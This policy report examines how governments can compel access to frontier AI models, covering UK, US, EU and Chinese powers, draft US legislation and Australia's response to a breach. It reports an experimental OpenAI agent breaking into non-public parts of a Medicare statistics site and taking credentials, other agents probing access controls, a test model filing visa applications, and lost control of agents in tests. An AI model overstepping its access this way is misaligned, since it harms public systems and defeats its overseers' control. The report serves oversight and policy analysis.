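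The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Soon afterwards, on 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just disclosed incidents affecting government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A State Department spokesman said that in one of them, a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

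On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor has enough access to disagree with the company.

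### The request to keep models from AISI

A developer's willingness to share a model with AISI isn't always enough to secure access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, citing a Politico report of 24 September. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

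Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said only a set of US organisations could use it. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, a change described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two news reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so AISI went without early access for somewhat longer. By 10 November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

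The American reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation that holds it increases the risk of a leak, and AISI had lost control of agents in its own tests in July. But the delay deprived both countries of evidence. AISI has far more staff than CAISI and, judging by developers' reports, finds more vulnerabilities. The two governments could have tested the models at the same time under shared security rules.

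A British law compelling access would not have fully solved this problem. Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from the UK and a request to refuse it from the US government, which had used export controls against the company three months earlier. The UK would have needed both Washington and Anthropic to agree.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. CAISI kept its access to models that month. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to object to the publication ban.

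Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role and agreed that foreign theft and attacks on American technology were serious dangers. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". His best argument was that CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which included security weaknesses, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Classified reports can't do this for businesses that aren't allowed to read them.

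Budd also argued that open findings help other researchers, who can build on the tests. Those researchers can also find mistakes in the tests. If CAISI concluded in secret that a model was safe only because its testers had used too small a computing budget, nobody outside CAISI could point out the error.

The letter did not restore the reports, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. The public could read its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 because AISI published it. An agency that the White House can instruct to stop publishing is a weak source of public warnings, even if it has good access to models.

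### What the EU and China can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission compel developers to cooperate. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

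The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses access or gives false information. The Commission therefore has all four powers in some form, though confidentiality rules limit what it can publish.

A developer can release a model in the EU without prior approval, and the Commission usually has to act after the release. So far it has relied mainly on requests for information. By December 2026 it had been able to enforce the rules for only four months, so nobody knows how quickly it could obtain a model against a developer's wishes, or whether it would have enough skilled testers to examine the model.

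China intervenes before a public launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most public chatbots. A company normally can't launch its chatbot until officials accept the filing, so the process works much like licensing. Regulators may also inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help.

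Under the accompanying technical requirements, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, the company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Setting both limits is good practice, because with only the first, a model could pass by refusing everything.

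Most of the test questions concern what a chatbot tells the public. The first category of forbidden content is material that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state. A model could pass these tests and still be able to break into a bank's network. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover the internal-use stage. China's system shows that a government can compel early access to models on a large scale, and that officials may use that access to control speech.

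### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed American proposal for compulsory access is the discussion draft of Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI, to examine them every six months, and give it access to the unredacted documents, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier would have to describe in its report any important restriction the developer placed on its access.

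Like the auditors required by Illinois, these verifiers would check whether a company follows its own framework, but they would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. CAISI could demand an extra audit after an incident. A verifier would have seven days to tell CAISI if new evidence undermined its earlier conclusion, and the developer would have another seven to respond.

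The draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. A loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would a failure of its safeguards. The hypothetical break-in at the freight company in Rotterdam would almost certainly be reportable under the draft, though the state laws probably would not cover it.

The standard for judging safeguards is weaker than it looks, because it accepts them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both weighted by likelihood and size. Read literally, this would allow a model with expected benefits of $100 billion to have a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. British nuclear regulation avoids this result by setting an upper limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are.

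The draft does not expressly give anyone the power to stop a release. Verifiers can recommend corrections, and the developer must report what action it has taken on them, "if any". The attorney general can ask a court to order compliance or to impose a fine of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford the maximum fine for a long time. A court order would be much more effective, but only if the developer had broken a specific duty.

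One clause would make it harder to act on what CAISI learns. If a company gives CAISI information under CAISI's general duties, governments could not use it to regulate the activity it concerns, and CAISI could not publish it without the company's consent. The clause presumably encourages companies to be frank. But those duties include reviewing audits and referring problems to the attorney general. It is unclear how CAISI could do that without using the information, and a court might have to decide.

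The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had examined, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason to be careful. The main remaining deterrent is that CAISI can revoke a verifier's licence, and must do so if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

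The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It does not delay this override, but it would give large developers a year to publish a framework and hire a verifier. Some state duties could therefore lapse up to a year before their federal replacements began. Both the federal duties and the ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In August, Trahan was also backing a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. Nolan reports that she argued AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

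### What developers propose, and the charge of capture

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal regulation in June 2026. Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's plan closely and identifies the main difference between the two plans as what happens after a model does badly in an evaluation. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release, whether or not developers agreed, but without the power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

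Under OpenAI's plan, the value of the evaluation would depend on CAISI's budget. Suppose CAISI has one team, each model takes three weeks to test and the deadline is 30 days. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 21 and the second on day 42, so the second and third models could go on sale before the team finishes testing them.

Khan also identifies ways companies could influence their regulator. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its testing methods with the companies it would test. An institution that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, which for now is the developers. Khan suggests the government could instead run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

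In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Under his plan, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan would let officials intervene during training, before a model exists that someone could steal or misuse.

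Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Companies capture a regulator when they shape its rules or decisions in their own interest. A large company may welcome expensive rules if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Khan similarly argues that audits and evaluations under OpenAI's plan could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to build its first frontier model.

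Whether the plan entrenches large companies depends mostly on where the thresholds are and who pays for the tests. Anthropic could pay for evaluations more easily than a new rival and would have strong influence over their design. But a power to block risky training would affect the most advanced developers first, including Anthropic, and a waiting period would give their competitors time to catch up. Lawmakers could exempt small developers of less capable models and use fees on the largest companies to pay for a new entrant's first evaluation.

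Voluntary arrangements are also vulnerable to regulatory capture. The companies at the White House in August saw rules that their smaller competitors could not read, and those rules reportedly favour closed models. An open legislative process at least lets competitors and critics object to a clause before it becomes binding.

In the UK, the Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel access and that gaining one would require legislation.

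### Voluntary or compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it is faster than legislation, and at the start it is. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design a framework, while the draft Act would give developers a year after its passage to hire a verifier. But a voluntary arrangement can end in a day. AISI spent almost three years building relationships with developers, then temporarily lost early access because a third party asked the developers to withhold it.

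They also argue that companies are more candid with testers who can't punish them. OpenAI's staff stayed in Washington to answer CAISI's questions about GPT-5.6, and developers have given AISI versions of their models without the usual safeguards. A company that expected a fine for every bad result might send lawyers instead. Yet the AI Office found that the documents companies volunteered after the summer's incidents were insufficient. Companies are also least likely to be candid when they have something serious to hide, which is when a government most needs access.

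American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Accidents and crimes aren't protected, and reporting doesn't exempt an airline from inspection. An AI law could similarly protect developers that promptly report near misses while requiring them to provide their models for testing. The draft Act's ban on using information to regulate is broader than aviation's protection because it isn't limited to honest mistakes.

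Secrecy would continue even if the state could compel access. The EU keeps much of what it receives confidential, and the draft Act would exempt audit reports from the federal freedom-of-information law. A duty to publish matters more. A law could require the testing agency to announce which models it tested, how long it had them, what access it lacked and whether it found a serious danger, while keeping the details of any attack secret. It could also forbid the White House to suppress that announcement without giving Congress a written reason. Such a law would have addressed Budd's complaint without revealing the NSA's benchmark.

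The best argument against compulsory powers is that officials may abuse them. A president could delay a critic's model and quickly approve a supporter's, or use safety tests to control a chatbot's answers about politics. The June suspension makes this fear more credible, but officials acted under a system that was officially voluntary. Without a specific law, they relied on export controls, which provided no clear standard or deadline and little chance of appeal.

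The danger of abuse differs greatly between the four powers. Testing a safe model wastes some of the government's time and a little of the developer's, but stopping one deprives everyone of its benefits, so the power to stop models needs much tighter limits. Congress could make access compulsory for the most capable models and let officials halt a release for, say, 14 days if tests found a specified danger. To extend the halt, officials would have to present their evidence to a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary. Fable 5 was offline for more than 14 days, and no judge reviewed the evidence before the model returned.

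## What countries without a frontier developer can do

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, and their officials have few ways to compel one in California to cooperate. But their governments still decide what companies may sell to their citizens, what their agencies buy and how well they protect their computer systems. Australia began to rethink all three in 2026, after an American company took months to tell it about a break-in.

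### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, an Australian state. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model instead got into non-public parts of a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

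OpenAI later said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no patient records (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). That month OpenAI's models also obtained system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and survey statistics from Victoria's health department. They tried to get past the access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare but failed.

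OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face hack in July led it to search billions of earlier training and test runs. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the hack on 24 July, apparently nobody in Australia or at OpenAI knew that an OpenAI model had entered an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

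Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the website had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government had made it public by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

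| Stage of the delay | Dates in 2026 | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| The prime minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A staffed contact point and a rule for alerting senior officials |

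If Australia had given developers 72 hours to report, as New York will, OpenAI's deadline would have been 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved more time, but Australia has the least control over that. The government could have avoided the last nine days of delay by itself, without a new law. American and European incident deadlines would have helped little, since they require companies to report to American and European officials.

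The first report also seems to have been wrong. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that trusted the email had less reason to replace its passwords and keys. A reporting law should therefore require a company to correct its first report as it learns more.

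### Did OpenAI break the law?

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, and it can apply to someone abroad if the computer is in Australia. But prosecutors must prove that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A court can't convict a model, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access.

This may be why OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports, citing the *Guardian*. Several Australian AI experts had called for prosecution. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

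Privacy law was no more useful. It requires an organisation to report serious breaches of personal information that it holds, so any duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model had taken personal records. Services Australia has been slow to report data breaches in the past, taking 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 out of 165, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

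### What Australia proposes

Albanese called the direct effects of the breach "minor" but said the incident was "completely unacceptable". On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. It withheld the review at first but has since published it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's initial disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an AI agent that broke in while looking for statistics.

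The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes *Information Age*, asked where people with the skills for this would come from.

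The review recommends considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also recommends exploring protections for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. It suggests protections similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use what a company voluntarily tells the government's cyber agencies about an attack.

A third recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that someone at the company intended the break-in, a requirement that probably protected OpenAI.

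The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and criminal penalties would give companies another reason not to do such searches. Parliament could reduce this risk by treating a thorough search and a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

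Albanese also avoided saying whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules. That depends on whether the rules cover a developer's conduct or only the products it sells in Australia. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, so independent tests of commercial models would not have detected the problem. One of the six duties the government is considering would require security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which could cover such a model.

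### Selling, buying and making agreements

Australia's standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express. How much a country can demand this way depends on how much the company earns there. If obeying a country's rules costs a developer $20 million a year, the developer will probably comply if it makes a profit of $200 million there, and will probably leave if it makes only $5 million.

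A small country can improve its position by making its rules easy to follow. It could accept the safety framework that a company already writes for New York, or the model report that it sends to the EU's AI Office, and add only a duty to warn its own officials about incidents that affect the country. A company would have little reason to leave a market to avoid submitting a document it has already written.

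Banning a company that refuses a country's conditions for market access would not remove the danger, because an agent running in California can reach an Australian website whether or not its developer has Australian customers. The country would also lose the company's products and its best means of influencing the company. Such conditions are even less effective against someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, because there may be no sale to regulate.

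A government can also set conditions as a customer. When buying an AI service, it could require the supplier to share its test results, report any incident that affects government systems within three days and keep the relevant logs for investigators. It can write these terms into a contract without new legislation. The terms bind only companies that sign the contract, and a small agency may have to accept a supplier's standard terms, though several agencies buying together could demand more.

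Countries and companies can also agree in advance how to warn each other. The Australian review recommends closer exchange of information with developers, including secondments of staff. It also recommends that the government encourage companies to do research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. This could instead give the companies leverage over the government, since a company that employs hundreds of Australians can threaten to move those jobs elsewhere. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also be reluctant to criticise it.

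Without such agreements, a government depends on the developer's goodwill. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend.

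### Defences that work against any model

A country can secure its own systems without a developer's cooperation. Doing so would also help against criminals using downloadable models, whom no reporting agreement covers.

iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes official advice that Australian agencies don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. The advice points them to existing security guidance, including the "Essential Eight", a list of basic measures such as installing updates promptly and limiting administrators' access. PM&C similarly recommends replacing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet.

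The June incidents offer some support for this advice. The access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare stopped OpenAI's agents, while the Medicare portal's did not. But these agents were looking for statistics, and a criminal who directed an equally capable model at the institute's controls for weeks might have got through them.

Basic security may also not be enough against flaws nobody has found yet. In October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a widely used programming language. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said Australia needed to be able to use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others did. Agencies can maintain basic security and also use AI to look for flaws, but a department that hasn't installed last year's updates will benefit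 more from installing them than from a new AI tool.

### The international network and Singapore's part in it

Countries that can't test every frontier model themselves can share the work. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

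The network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its four parts:

1. Evaluators should define what they want to learn and choose suitable tests.
2. They should make results comparable by paying attention to how the model runs and how they score its answers.
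3. They should keep refining their methods to get the model's best relevant performance.
4. They should keep proper logs and check for common faults.

The second part is especially useful to a country that relies on others' test results, because a model can fail a test under one institute's computing budget and pass it under another's.

Members have also run tests together. In one, led by Singapore's institute, nine members tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated requests covering five areas, such as privacy and violent crime. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied between languages. Singapore could not easily have found native speakers of all ten languages alone, and a developer that tested mainly in English might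 not have noticed these differences.

Singapore's institute has also written about how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Suppose a Singaporean bank builds a customer assistant on an American model. The model may have done well in its developer's tests, but the bank has connected it to customers' accounts, added its own instructions and used it in several languages. Under the institute's approach, testers would identify the risks of that use, build a realistic test environment with representative data, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. They would grade the system using a combination of fixed rules, AI graders and human reviewers.

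Testing AI systems as deployed, such as a bank's customer assistant, is a sensible speciality for a small institute because it needs the bank's cooperation but not the developer's. It can find dangers that testing the model alone would miss, such as the assistant revealing one customer's balance to another. It shows much less about what a skilled hacker could do with the model.

Members also get free tools and advice. AISI recently released an engineering playbook for evaluators. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with quick tests and investigate further only if those find something. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help an attacker or let a developer train its model on the questions.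 But the network's guidance doesn't give members access to unreleased models.

### Measuring a country's readiness

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work. They used public information available by 31 August 2026 and 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions, including institutions and organisation, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability and ecosystem governance.

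Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on the other three dimensions: reporting incidents and sharing near misses, controlling how companies deploy models, and managing data, supply chains and open-source software. In each of these areas, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements. Many governments have therefore created an office responsible for AI without giving it a reliable way to learn about accidents.

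The researchers rightly warn against treating the results as a ranking of countries. A public document can show that a government has a reporting procedure, but not that anyone follows it. If two countries each published an email address for reporting AI incidents, they would look the same on paper, even if one had staff who answered within an hour and the other checked its inbox once a day, as Services Australia did.

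Scores based on public documents can also be too low. The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so an assessor using only public sources could give the US little credit for it, however good it is. A government that publishes many plans may therefore score better than one that does more in secret.

A drill would measure readiness more directly than reading documents. With each government's consent, an assessor could send it a realistic but harmless incident report on an unannounced date and record how long the report took to reach someone with the authority to act. Such a drill could have exposed Australia's nine-day delay before a real incident did. It would cost more, and few governments would want the results published.

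### Relying on other countries' tests

The main reason to rely on another country's evaluations is cost. AISI's budget of £66 million a year is about £1 for each person in the UK. An institute of the same size would cost a country of five million about £13 per person. It would test the same models as AISI, so it would repeat much of AISI's work. It would also have to compete for the same few experts, and developers might still refuse it early access.

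A foreign institute chooses tests to serve its own government. American testers may check whether a model can attack American power stations, and have no reason to look at Australian health websites. If many countries rely on one institute, they will share its mistakes. A test run with too little computing power could lead 20 governments to believe a dangerous model was harmless.

A country that tests frontier models can also stop sharing its results, as the US did when it halted CAISI's reports. In September, the UK's AISI also lacked early access to new American models, so any country that relied on both institutes had less evidence about them just as OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

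Selective publication can be misleading as well. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that the testing country publishes its results for 80% of the safe ones but only 40% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will publish nothing about 60 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. A model without a published result then has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so other governments should treat the missing result as a warning. If the country publishes no results for any model, the chance remains 10%.

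A small country can protect itself by keeping a few experts who can question foreign results and repeat the most important tests. Repeating a test is much cheaper than creating one, as AISI's Zero Energy range showed. A country that could borrow such a range could test models as soon as they went on sale, but the developers' safeguards might hide some of the models' abilities. It could test downloadable models without those safeguards, though these models lag some months behind the best closed ones.

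It could also ask its partners for a more limited promise. Even if they keep their test results secret, they would tell it when they find that a model poses a serious danger to, say, hospital networks. Hospitals could then install updates sooner and disconnect systems that don't have to be online, without knowing how an attack works.
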